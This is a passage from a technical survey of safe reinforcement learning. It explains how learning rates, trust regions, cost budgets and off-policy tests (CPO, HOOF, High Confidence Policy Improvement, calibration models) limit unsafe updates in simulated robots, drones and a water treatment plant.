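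$$\mu(\theta_+) + 1.28\,\sigma(\theta_+) \le 0$$

Here a positive value means a violation, and the factor 1.28 corresponds to a predicted 90% chance of meeting the constraint. Too high a learning rate can still result in a large proposed change, but the updated parameters must pass this check.

Airaldi and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning with two safe versions on a simulated drone. One safe version started without safety data, and the other had five data points from earlier simulations. They ran 100 simulations of 50 flights each, with random wind. The controller started with errors of about 20% in its model of the drone, which caused poor flights and large safety violations. The safe versions had 57% and 64% fewer unsafe flights than ordinary Q-learning and also learned faster.

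That still leaves more than a third of the unsafe flights. One likely reason is that when no parameters meet the required 90% probability, the algorithm lowers the requirement until some do. Without earlier data, it had to do this at the start of learning, when its predictions were poor. Airaldi and colleagues suggest keeping a backup configuration known to be safe, which would be better on real equipment than accepting a lower probability.

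The method also assumes that violations depend only on the controller's parameters, so each simulated flight had the same start and destination. A live system may start each task in a different state, and its equipment may wear out. The method could treat some of these changes as contexts, but the Gaussian processes would need more data for each one.

The number of policy parameters is a bigger obstacle. Fifty flights can provide useful information about three parameters, but not about the thousands of weights in a typical neural policy. An operator could freeze most of the network and let the learner adjust only a few parameters under such limits, as Tokmak and colleagues did with their corrections to a trained policy. The learner could then fix only the problems that those parameters affect.

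## Choosing the size of each update so that performance or safety cannot fall far

Airaldi and colleagues' drone had to fly, sometimes unsafely, before their algorithm could predict which updates were dangerous. Other methods calculate in advance a bound on how much worse the next policy could be than the current one, and choose the learning rate or batch size at every update to keep that worst case acceptable. A formula gives the setting, so nobody has to try bad values on the live system. However, the formulas require very small steps or very large batches, and the algorithms in common use take much larger steps than the formulas allow.

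### The largest step that cannot hurt

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and let $g$ be its gradient, which points in the direction where the return rises fastest. If the return rose in a straight line, a step of $\alpha g$ would gain $\alpha\lVert g\rVert^2$. In reality the slope changes along the way. If the curvature never exceeds a constant $L$, the gain is still at least

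$$J(\theta + \alpha g) - J(\theta) \ \ge\ \alpha \lVert g\rVert^2 - \frac{L}{2}\alpha^2 \lVert g\rVert^2$$

The first term grows in proportion to the learning rate $\alpha$, while the second, the possible loss from curvature, grows with $\alpha^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero shows that the guaranteed gain is largest at $\alpha = 1/L$, where it equals $\lVert g\rVert^2/(2L)$. The two terms cancel at $\alpha = 2/L$, and any larger learning rate could reduce the return.

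Suppose $L = 200$ and the gradient has length 2. A learning rate of 0.005 guarantees a gain of at least 0.01. A rate of 0.01 guarantees only that the return won't fall, and a rate of 0.02 could lose up to 0.08. Because $L$ covers every policy the learner could reach, it stays valid as learning proceeds, unlike the measured margins that a safe Bayesian search relies on.

For a Gaussian policy whose mean is a weighted sum of fixed features, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2022), in *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients*, used the value

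$$L = \frac{2M^2R}{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $M$ is the greatest length of the feature vector, $R$ is the largest possible reward, $\sigma$ is the policy's standard deviation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An engineer can know all four before learning starts, and none of them depends on how the system responds to the learner's actions. The table sets $M$ and $R$ to 1.

| Standard deviation | Discount factor | $L$ | Best guaranteed step, $1/L$ |
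|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20,000 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2,000,000 | 0.0000005 |

The last row of the table applies to the example controller. At a learning rate of 0.0167, the controller's lucky action of 0.75 moved the mean by 0.25. At the learning rate in that row, the same action would move it by 0.0000075.

The formula also ties the learning rate to exploration. Doubling $\sigma$ permits a step four times as large, because a more random policy averages over more actions and its return changes more gradually. But more randomness also means more violations. Similarly, shortening the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 permits a step 100 times as large but hides delayed harm. The formula protects only the return, so a tuner should not be free to raise $\sigma$ or lower $\gamma$ to get a larger step. In separate work from 2020, Papini and colleagues studied Gaussian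 policies whose standard deviation adapts during learning. They also warn that a very conservative method could prevent exploration and make some tasks hard to learn.

### Paying for the guarantee with data

A real learner has only an estimate $\hat g$ of the gradient, from a batch of $N$ episodes. Its error shrinks as the batch grows, and with high probability is at most $b/\sqrt{N}$ for some constant $b$. For a fixed batch, the step with the largest guaranteed gain becomes

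$$\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\left(1 - \frac{b}{\sqrt{N}\,\lVert\hat g\rVert}\right)$$

With a huge batch, the step size is $1/L$ again. When the possible error is as large as the estimate, the step size falls to zero, because the update could point the wrong way.

A larger batch always improves the guarantee, so Papini and colleagues maximise the guaranteed gain per episode instead. This gives

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2L}, \qquad N = \frac{4b^2}{\lVert\hat g\rVert^2}$$

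At this batch size the error is at most half the length of the estimated gradient. Their algorithm, Safe Policy Gradient, runs the current policy one episode at a time, recomputes $\hat g$ and $N$ after each, and updates the policy only when it has enough episodes. It then discards the batch and starts again. When the gradient's length halves, the required batch size quadruples, so learning slows down as the policy approaches its best performance.

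Two earlier papers used the same idea. *Adaptive Step-Size for Policy Gradient Methods* (Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta, 2013) set the learning rate from a bound for Gaussian policies, and *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) also set the batch size. Papini and colleagues later pointed out that the bound behind both papers strictly covers only updates that use the exact gradient, and that it includes the size of the range of actions, which is infinite for a Gaussian policy. They describe their own result as the first rigorous guarantee for updates with an estimated gradient.

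"Safe" in all this work means that no update makes the expected return worse. This is a stricter form of the baseline standard, in which each policy becomes the baseline for the next. The designer has to express every danger through the reward and start from a policy that is already safe. To cover a whole run, the algorithm divides the permitted chance of failure among the updates, giving update $k$ a fraction $1/(k(k+1))$ of it. These fractions add up to at most 1, however long learning lasts. The guarantee does not cover separate safety limits or a single unlucky episode.

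The simplest experiment shows how long an update can take. It is a one-dimensional control task with episodes of 10 steps, a discount factor of 0.9 and a single policy parameter. For this task, the paper's formula gives $b \approx 990$ for one update with a 5% chance of failure. If the gradient has length 1, the update needs about 3.9 million episodes, or 39 million actions, which would take 15 months at one action a second. The system runs only the current policy during that time, so the wait does no harm if that policy is good, but it leaves the operator stuck with the policy if it is merely tolerable.

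In simulation, where waiting matters little, expected performance never fell over five runs of the one-dimensional task, as the method promises. Safe Policy Gradient also learned faster than the 2017 method, mostly because its steps were over 100 times larger in most updates. Using $1/L$ instead of $1/(2L)$ sped up early learning but gave a worse policy in the long run.

On the second task, CartPole, the researchers relaxed the guarantee to let performance drop somewhat below the best level so far. They also ran an ordinary policy-gradient method with the same learning rate, a fixed batch of 100 episodes and no guarantee, and its performance did not swing significantly either. They took this as a sign that their settings were still too cautious. They call their contribution mostly theoretical, and it covers only policies with fixed features, which excludes ordinary neural networks.

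### Limiting the change in the policy

With a neural network, the same change in the weights can alter the policy's behaviour a little or a lot. A more useful measure of step size is the change in the probabilities of actions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta\mu$, it equals $(\Delta\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

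A trust region is the set of policies whose average divergence from the current one is at most a chosen limit $\delta$. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, searches this region for the policy with the highest predicted return. The limit $\delta$ replaces the learning rate in setting the size of each update, but someone still has to choose it.

With a typical divergence limit of 0.01, the example controller's mean can move by at most $0.1 \times \sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.014$ in one update. The large update that took it to 0.85 had a divergence of 3.1, so a trust region would have blocked it. A step of the maximum permitted size raises expected violations from 0.03 to 0.06 per 1,000 actions, but ten such steps in the same direction bring the mean to 0.74 and violations to 4.9 per 1,000. A trust region limits how fast a policy becomes dangerous, which gives an operator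 time to notice, but it doesn't stop the drift.

A limit on the average divergence can also allow a large change in rare states. If one kind of state makes up 1% of the learner's experience, an update could reach the limit with a divergence of 1 in that kind of state and none elsewhere. The controller's mean would then jump by 0.14 there, and that rare state may well be the emergency that matters most.

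### Constrained policy optimisation

To stop the drift, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, added a cost budget to the trust region. Their algorithm, CPO, works as follows:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ and estimate the reward advantage and cost advantage of each action, meaning how much more reward or cost it leads to than the policy's average in that state.
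2. Within the trust region, find the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the budget.
3. If no policy there meets the budget, ignore reward and take a recovery step that lowers the predicted cost as much as possible.
4. Shrink the step until estimates from the recorded data agree that it meets the limits.

The predictions assume that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. It won't quite, because different actions lead to different states, and the error can build up over the whole horizon. Achiam and colleagues proved that the expected cost after an update from step 2 is at most

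$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \ \le\ d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $d$ is the budget and $\varepsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. Take $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The possible excess is $0.1414 \times 0.99 \times 0.1 / 0.0001 \approx 140$. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 under any policy, however reckless, so the bound rules out nothing.

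| Discount factor | Possible excess at $\delta = 0.01$ | Highest total cost possible | $\delta$ needed for an excess of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 140 | 100 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.995 | 563 | 200 | 0.00000003 |

The last row uses the discount factor and $\delta$ from the CPO experiments, where the budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10.

A limit of 5 in 10 million would make the bound informative at a discount of 0.99, but learning would be very slow. The example controller's mean could move by only 0.0001 per update, so going from 0.6 to 0.7 would take about 990 updates instead of 8. At one action a second and 50,000 steps per update (a batch size from the CPO experiments), that would take 19 months instead of 5 days.

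This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it holds $\varepsilon$ at 0.1. A smaller update usually makes $\varepsilon$ smaller too, since a policy's expected advantage over itself is zero. If $\varepsilon$ shrank in proportion to $\sqrt{\delta}$, a limit of about 0.00007 would be enough. But nothing guarantees this, because $\delta$ restricts the average change over states while $\varepsilon$ depends on the worst state. An operator also can't measure $\varepsilon$ in advance, because that would require knowing the cost advantages in states the learner may never have visited.

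Achiam and colleagues derived an update that provably stays within budget, but they knew it would be too small to be useful, so they replaced it with the trust region to allow larger steps. In the first version of their paper, *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) wrote that TRPO is very efficient but cannot be considered safe, and that PPO is even further from its origins in safe learning.

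### Do these methods behave better than their bounds?

A bound describes the worst system that fits its assumptions, and most systems are much better than that. Defenders of trust regions can therefore reply that the bound explains why the method works, and that experiments are the right way to measure how well it works.

The original experiments support them. CPO trained neural networks on five combinations of simulated robot and task. In one of them, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle wider than its safe area. CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit and roughly kept it there, while a comparison method that adjusted a Lagrange multiplier usually met the limit by the end but exceeded it along the way. CPO succeeded partly because, in most tasks, the researchers added an extra margin to the cost. This margin was a learned prediction of imminent danger, and it almost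 entirely made up for the approximation errors.

One of CPO's own hyperparameters could also make it unsafe. It controls how much weight later events receive in the estimate of cost advantages. With a weight of 1, which applies no extra discount, the learners controlling the more complex robots greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. The researchers compared three values in simulation and found that 0.5 worked better. On a live system, this search would have involved the unsafe steps that CPO is designed to prevent.

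Another approach adjusts how far the learner may move from an existing baseline policy. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021) start each update with a trust-region step, pull the result toward the baseline, then move it to the nearest policy that appears to meet the cost budget. The permitted distance from the baseline starts small and grows whenever cost has risen or reward has fallen since the last update. On five control tasks, the method averaged 10 times fewer violations and 40% more reward than earlier safe algorithms. The rule makes sense for the problem they studied, where the baseline itself may break the constraint. An operator with a trusted controller would want the opposite, because this rule lets the learner move further from the baseline just after cost rises or reward falls.

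More recent evidence is less favorable to CPO. *SB-TRPO* compared CPO and nine other methods with a new algorithm on seven simulated tasks, with a cost budget of zero. The new algorithm mixes two trust-region steps, one that raises reward as much as possible and one that lowers cost as much as possible. A hyperparameter called the safety bias, $\beta$, sets the fraction of the best available cost reduction that the mixture must achieve.

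Suppose the reward step would raise predicted cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With $\beta = 0.75$, the mixture of the two steps must lower predicted cost by $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$. The algorithm therefore gives the cost step a weight of $2.5/3 \approx 0.83$ and the reward step the remaining 0.17, which changes predicted cost by $0.17 - 1.67 = -1.5$. At $\beta = 1$ the idealised rule reduces to CPO.

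The table shows results after 20 million steps, averaged over five runs. Episodes with any violation count as zero reward.

| Task | Violation-free episodes, CPO | Violation-free episodes, SB-TRPO | Reward, CPO | Reward, SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 99% | 0.96 | 7.5 |
| Point Push | 77% | 79% | −1.2 | 0.33 |
| Car Push | 93% | 71% | −1.3 | 0.38 |
| Point Goal | 86% | 68% | −1.3 | 1.6 |
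| Car Goal | 82% | 66% | −0.73 | 1.4 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 100% | 880 | 860 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 99% | 98% | −3.8 | 48 |

CPO often stayed fairly safe by achieving almost nothing. On Car Circle, its updates were mostly at right angles to the direction of higher reward or pointed away from it, which suggests that it spent much of its time on recovery steps. Even with a budget of zero, it had violations in 14% of its Point Goal episodes. That rate is far below what a vacuous bound would allow, but an operator who sets a budget of zero wants no violations at all.

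SB-TRPO did useful work on every task, but on three of them it had roughly two to four times as many episodes with violations as CPO. Its researchers set $\beta$ to 0.75 by hand throughout. When they varied it from 0.6 to 0.9, higher values gave more safety and less reward, in a nearly linear trade-off. The results were not very sensitive to the exact value, which helps when $\beta$ must be chosen without trials. But a tuner that optimizes only reward would lower $\beta$, so on a live system $\beta$ needs the same protection as the cost budget. The theorem for the practical algorithm guarantees that cost will fall if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough, but it doesn't specify how small. The researchers recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

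A method can also start badly and still behave well on average by the end of training, as happened in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. An operator who relies on good experimental results instead of the bound therefore needs results from early in training, on a similar system.

The bounds are still useful for adjusting settings that already work. Suppose a trust region of $\delta = 0.01$ has worked well at a discount of 0.99, and an engineer wants to raise the discount to 0.995. If $\varepsilon$ is unchanged, keeping the worst-case excess the same requires a $\delta$ about 16 times smaller, or 0.0006. This may be more cautious than necessary, but it is a sensible first value, and the engineer can choose it before the learner acts.

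## Judging a setting on recorded data before it acts

Worst-case bounds make little use of what the learner has already observed. A live system records states, actions and rewards, and a tuner can use this record to estimate how a new policy would perform before it controls anything, a method called off-policy evaluation. To compare five learning rates, the tuner computes the policy each would produce, estimates the value of all five from the same data, and puts only one in control.

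The estimates work well when the new policy is close to the old one and episodes are short. They are much worse at revealing dangers that are absent from the recorded data.

### Reweighting the record

Suppose a controller chooses between a low valve opening, which earns 0.5, and a high one, which earns 1. The current policy chooses the high opening 20% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. A candidate policy would choose it 40% of the time. Importance sampling weights each recorded reward by the action's probability under the candidate, divided by its probability under the current policy. The weight is $0.4/0.2 = 2$ for a high opening and $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$ for a low one. If the record has 20 high openings and 80 low ones, the estimate is

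$$\frac{20 \times 2 \times 1 + 80 \times 0.75 \times 0.5}{100} = 0.7$$

which is the candidate's true average. The calculation needs the two policies' probabilities but no model of the valve.

When actions affect later states, the weight has to cover the whole sequence, so the tuner multiplies the ratios:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

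Ten high openings in a row get a weight of 1,024, while ten low ones get 0.06. A few rare episodes can therefore dominate the estimate, so it depends heavily on whether the record includes them. The average squared weight in this example is 1.25 for one step and $1.25^H$ for $H$ steps. As a rule of thumb, the tuner needs $1.25^H$ times as many recorded episodes as it would if it ran the candidate directly. The table shows how many recorded episodes match 100 direct ones.

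| Steps per episode | Candidate chooses high 22% of the time | Candidate chooses high 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 125 |
| 10 | 103 | 931 |
| 50 | 113 | 7 million |
| 100 | 128 | 490 billion |

This exponential growth is known as the curse of horizon. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) shows that it occurs even in very simple problems. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) considers a record of random actions and a candidate that never acts randomly. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, only about one recorded episode in a million would match the candidate's actions, and the method gives all the others a weight of zero.

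### HOOF

Paul, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Fast Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning for Policy Gradient Methods*, used importance sampling to tune a learner during a single run. Their algorithm, Hyperparameter Optimisation on the Fly (HOOF), repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of data.
2. Draw random hyperparameter settings and compute the policy that each would produce from this batch.
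3. Estimate each candidate's return from the same batch.
4. Discard any candidate whose KL divergence from the current policy exceeds a limit.
5. Adopt the remaining candidate with the highest estimate.

The fourth step applies to simple gradient methods, since natural-gradient methods already approximately limit the divergence. HOOF needs no extra interaction with the system, and it never runs the candidates it rejects. Hakhverdyan's online tuner, by contrast, had to run each setting for 200,000 steps to test whether it was bad.

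HOOF uses weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat J(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\sum_k w_k R_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $R_k$ is the return of recorded trajectory $k$. The result is a weighted average of recorded returns, which makes it slightly biased but much less variable. Paul and colleagues also argue that HOOF only needs to rank the candidates correctly, which is easier than estimating their values. In a demonstration, they drew ten samples from one Gaussian and used them to estimate an average under six Gaussians, whose means were 0 to 5 standard deviations away. The estimates were worse for more distant Gaussians, but their order remained reliable.

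In the first experiments, HOOF tuned the learning rate of A2C, an algorithm similar to PPO but without clipping, on four simulated robots. At each update, it compared 100 random learning rates, at first between 0 and 0.01, with a divergence limit of 0.03. It raised the top of the range by a quarter when every candidate met the limit, and lowered it when more than 80% exceeded the limit. Over 5 million steps, HOOF learned faster than A2C with its default learning rate on all four robots, and it reached a higher return on HalfCheetah and Walker. Performance changed little for limits between 0.01 and 0.07, but HOOF did not converge without a limit.

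In a second test, HOOF tuned the learning rate and entropy weight for 1 million steps. Paul and colleagues compared its result with the best result that a random search would find, on average, by trying a few points on a 121-point grid.

| Robot | HOOF, one run | Grid, one run | Grid, best of five | Grid, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 702 | −558 | 113 | 354 |
| Hopper | 321 | 109 | 240 | 287 |
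| Ant | 675 | −7,561 | 177 | 476 |
| Walker | 175 | 99 | 224 | 279 |

On three robots, one run of HOOF did better than ten runs of grid search. On Walker, five runs of grid search were enough to beat it. Some of the settings were so bad that a random setting on Ant averaged −7,561.

HOOF also worked with a natural policy gradient method, which limits how far each update can make the new policy diverge from the old one, much as a trust region does. HOOF tuned that limit, the discount factor and the weight on later rewards in the advantage estimates. With this tuning, the method learned much faster than TRPO with default settings and outperformed it on every robot except Walker, where there was no significant difference.

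These results depend on conditions that a live system may not meet. In the A2C experiments, each batch came from 40 copies of the simulator, each run for five steps. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, a divergence of 0.03 per step gives an average squared weight of about 1.35 over five steps, but about 400 over 100 steps. The short runs probably made the estimates much more usable. But a five-step record cannot show a vessel overheating 50 steps later, so the tuner would have to rely on the learner's value estimate to predict that.

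HOOF also evaluates a setting only by the next policy it produces, which could make it short-sighted in the same way as population-based training. It can tune only settings that directly change the update, so it can't tune the size of the network, for example.

### Adding a safety cost

Like the tuners that try one setting at a time, HOOF maximises reward alone. The obvious fix is to record cost separately, estimate each candidate's expected cost $\hat J_c$ with the same weights, and require

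$$\hat J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) + u \le d$$

where $d$ is the cost budget and $u$ is a margin for estimation error. If no candidate passes, the learner should keep its current policy.

Choosing a setting that keeps safety cost within a budget is harder than choosing one by reward, because the tuner needs an accurate estimate of the cost, not just a ranking. Even the safest of 100 candidates may exceed the budget. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls off-policy estimates of cost highly unstable and proposes an algorithm that avoids them.

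Rare violations are the worst case for these estimates. If the record contains no violations, every recorded cost is zero, and so is the estimated cost of every candidate, however dangerous. Only the margin $u$ can then account for the candidate's risk. Suppose the current policy has run for 300 episodes without a violation. With 95% confidence, its violation probability is at most about 1% per episode. If no possible episode has a weight above 5, the candidate's violation probability is at most 5%. Showing that the candidate's probability is below 1% would take about 1,500 episodes without a violation. With Gaussian policies the weights usually have no upper limit, so a designer would first have to restrict the candidate to bound them.

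Choosing among many candidates adds another bias. If 100 candidates are all slightly over budget and each has an independent 5% chance of looking safe by luck, the chance that at least one looks safe is 99.4%. HOOF evaluates its candidates on the same data, so their errors are not independent, but the tuner would still favour candidates whose risk the data understate.

### Test one candidate on fresh data

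Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, deal with this bias by keeping some data back. The user chooses a minimum performance $\rho_-$, such as that of the current policy, and an error probability $\delta$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Put one-fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a single candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test.
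3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound is at least $\rho_-$. Otherwise, keep the old policy.

Suppose $\rho_-$ is 0.6 and 100 test episodes have an average weighted return of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A 95% lower bound from Student's t-test is $0.70 - 1.66 \times 0.5/\sqrt{100} \approx 0.62$, so the candidate passes. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the bound is 0.57 and the old policy stays, even though the candidate still looks better on average.

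The t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed, which may be false when a few weights are huge. Thomas and colleagues also tested a bootstrap bound, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies, and a concentration inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution but needs more data. All three assume that the system does not change.

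On Mountain Car, no change passed the test based on the concentration inequality with 50 episodes, but a safe improvement passed with 900. Only 400 episodes were needed when the algorithm limited how far the candidate could move from the original policy and chose that limit by cross-validation. A repeated version of the procedure using the bootstrap could guarantee improvements with as few as 50 episodes. Thomas and colleagues found no wrongly approved policies in a small grid world or in an advertising task based on a large company's data. On Mountain Car, the error rate was below 0.6%, compared with the permitted 5%.

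An operator could combine this test with HOOF by computing one update per hyperparameter setting from the training set, choosing the most promising update, and testing only that one. A passing result would apply only to the next policy, not to the setting that produced it, so each update would need its own test.

The original test checks reward but not a separate safety limit. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies a similar check to safety performance, using importance-weighted data and a t-test before releasing a new policy. The t-test can fail badly if the cost only counts violations. When the recorded data contain none, the average cost and its standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound on the cost is also zero and every candidate passes. An operator should use a bound that stays above zero in this case, or measure how close the system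 came to its limit.

A better estimator can reduce the amount of data needed. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines a learned value estimate with importance weights that correct its errors. On Mountain Car, this method found much larger improvements than importance sampling alone, which could not accept policies that differed much from the current one.

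### How repeated tests use up the error allowance

If a tuner tests two policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of at least one error can be as high as 10%. Testing one policy at a time on new data avoids the selection bias, but the errors still add up over a long run. Thomas and colleagues' paper put the limit for any number of rounds at $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected this to

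$$\min\{1, k\delta\}$$

for $k$ rounds. At $\delta = 0.05$, the guarantee therefore covers nothing after 20 rounds, which a learner that updates every hour would reach within a day.

The operator can divide the allowance among the tests. To keep the total chance of error at most 5% over 1,000 updates, each test gets $\delta = 0.00005$. The data needed for a concentration bound of the same width grows in proportion to $\ln(2/\delta)$, so each test needs about 2.9 times as many episodes as at $\delta = 0.05$. That is practical for a system that produces many short episodes. If the number of updates is unknown, the operator could also use Papini and colleagues' shrinking fractions here, since they add up to at most 1.

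Reusing test data makes later tests more powerful, but it is harder to justify. One version of Thomas and colleagues' algorithm keeps old test episodes and adds new ones. The result of an earlier test affects which policy acts next, which in turn affects which candidate the algorithm proposes. The old episodes are therefore no longer independent of the candidate they are used to test. The researchers expected this effect to be small and recommended this version, but their theory does not cover it.

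Newer statistical tests let an operator check the results after every observation. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, explain how to use such tests to check many settings against a risk limit while controlling the overall chance of approving one that exceeds it. The paper covers settings applied after training, such as the confidence a model needs before it acts, but not learning rates. An operator could use these methods to choose a fixed policy's settings but would need another method for a policy that keeps changing.

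### Choosing how far to move from a safe policy

Two recent methods use recorded data to tune one hyperparameter, which sets how strongly the learner is kept close to a trusted policy. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) trains a new recommendation policy on one part of the logs and checks a lower bound on its performance on another. If the check fails, the algorithm keeps the new policy closer to the old one. This adjustment is sensible, but repeated checks on the same data can raise the chance of wrongly passing a policy above the allowed level unless the designer accounts for them.

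*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that accounts for the choice of setting. The method limits the new policy's probability of any action to $\beta$ times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the valve example, $\beta = 1.2$ cuts the candidate's 40% chance of a high opening to 24%, or about 29% after rescaling. The algorithm starts with a small $\beta$ and raises it until the estimated risk exceeds the user's limit. The estimate includes one imaginary observation with the worst possible loss, so it stays above zero even if the recorded data contain no losses.

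The guarantee limits expected loss to the user's chosen level plus a term that depends on how much $\beta$ would change if one data point were different. In a simulated sequence-design task, the share of unusable designs rose above 80% without the method. Setting the risk limit somewhat above 60% kept that share under control and slightly improved the final designs, because the optimiser wasted fewer attempts.

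Such limits are far too loose for dangerous equipment, although the method also met a limit of 20% in tests that selected training data. Its guarantee assumes that the mix of situations stays stable. A robot's own actions change that mix, so the guarantee would not carry over directly to long-running control.

### Running whole learners inside a model of the system

Importance sampling can evaluate the next update, but a learning rate may cause trouble only after thousands of updates. Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, instead use logs from an existing controller to build a simulator, which they call a calibration model. They run a complete learner in it with each candidate setting, then deploy the setting that gave the best results. The deployed learner starts learning from scratch, so the model only has to rank the settings correctly.

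The model works by stitching together recorded experience:

1. When the learner takes an action, find the three most similar state-action pairs in the logs.
2. Pick one of them at random, favouring the closest.
3. Give the learner the reward recorded there and move it to the recorded next state.
4. If nothing in the logs is close enough, end the episode with the worst return on record.

A neural network first learns to measure how similar two states are, counting them as close if one soon follows the other. This keeps the model from treating two points on opposite sides of a wall as neighbours. Every state comes from the logs, so the model cannot drift into impossible states over a long run, which is a common problem with neural simulators.

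Wang and colleagues prove that the model's estimate of total reward over $T$ steps is wrong by at most

$$\varepsilon_r T + \frac{\varepsilon_p\, r_{\max} T^2}{2}$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the largest errors in the model's rewards and transition probabilities, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With perfect rewards, $\varepsilon_p = 0.001$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and 15,000 steps, the possible error is 112,500, while the total reward cannot exceed 15,000. The researchers acknowledge that a bound that grows with $T^2$ is a serious limitation.

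In experiments, the method did much better than the bound suggests. The tests used logs of 5,000 steps from good controllers on two simple tasks. In Acrobot, a two-part pendulum must swing upward, and in Puddle World, the learner must reach a goal while avoiding puddles. The method tuned settings such as the learning rate and the amount of randomness in the policy. Over 30 sets of logs, it chose settings about as good as those a full search on the real task would have found. Neural-network models often chose poor ones. A fixed policy trained on the same logs generally did worse than a learner with random settings, which suggests that logs too limited to produce a good policy can still be used to choose good settings.

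Logs of only 500 steps also worked, as did logs from worse controllers. In another test, the researchers doubled the length and mass of Acrobot's first link after collecting the logs. Learners with the chosen settings adapted to the change and outperformed fixed policies from before it.

### When the logs contain no accidents

The method failed on CartPole. A good controller rarely drops the pole, so its logs contained almost no falls. The model built from them never simulated a fall, so nearly every hyperparameter setting looked excellent. Logs from a controller that failed twice as often did not solve the problem. Logs from a random controller worked better because they contained many falls, but the chosen settings were still poor because those logs had no examples of balancing for long.

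This is a serious problem for safety, because a well-run plant produces the kind of logs that failed. Causing accidents to collect data would defeat the purpose of tuning offline. An operator could add known failures from engineering models or past incidents, or count any move outside the logged region as a violation. The second option would favour settings that stay close to logged behaviour, but it might also reject useful exploration. Wang and colleagues suggest starting both the simulated and the real learner from a policy copied from the logs, which might avoid the CartPole failure, but they did not test this.

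The model also covers only early learning, so it works best for settings whose influence fades, such as the starting value of a learning rate that later adapts. A fixed learning rate could look acceptable in the model and still cause the kind of late collapse that Mesbahi and colleagues found after short tuning periods.

### Logs from a real water plant

Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tested calibration models on data from a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. The learner predicted sensor readings, such as the pressure on a filter membrane, and did not control anything. To be cautious, the researchers built five models, each leaving out a different block of the data, and judged each learning rate by its worst rank across the five.

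With a week of data, these models generally ranked the learning rates correctly, as judged by replaying later data the models had not seen. Two kinds of neural network did poorly, and their simulated sensor readings tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps.

Changes at the plant were harder to handle. The researchers trained a predictor on six months of data, then used a model built from another six months to choose the learning rate for training the predictor further. Very low rates worked well on data from one week later but poorly on data from three months later, when the predictor had more to relearn. Rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001 scored best in the model whichever period it was meant to represent. Starting the simulation from states that resembled the target period made little difference, even though the researchers took those states from the period itself, which an operator could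 not do in advance.

A control task would be harder, because the model would also have to predict how the plant responds to actions its operators never took. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tries to learn how long to hold buses at stops from records of buses that were not being held. Its tuner trains a policy on the records with each setting and ranks each policy by its own average value estimate. When the researchers checked the ranking in simulation, they found that some settings had produced policies that learned nothing useful. Wang and colleagues describe earlier results with this kind of score as mixed. The score also ranks finished policies, so it cannot show how a setting would behave in a learner that keeps changing after deployment.

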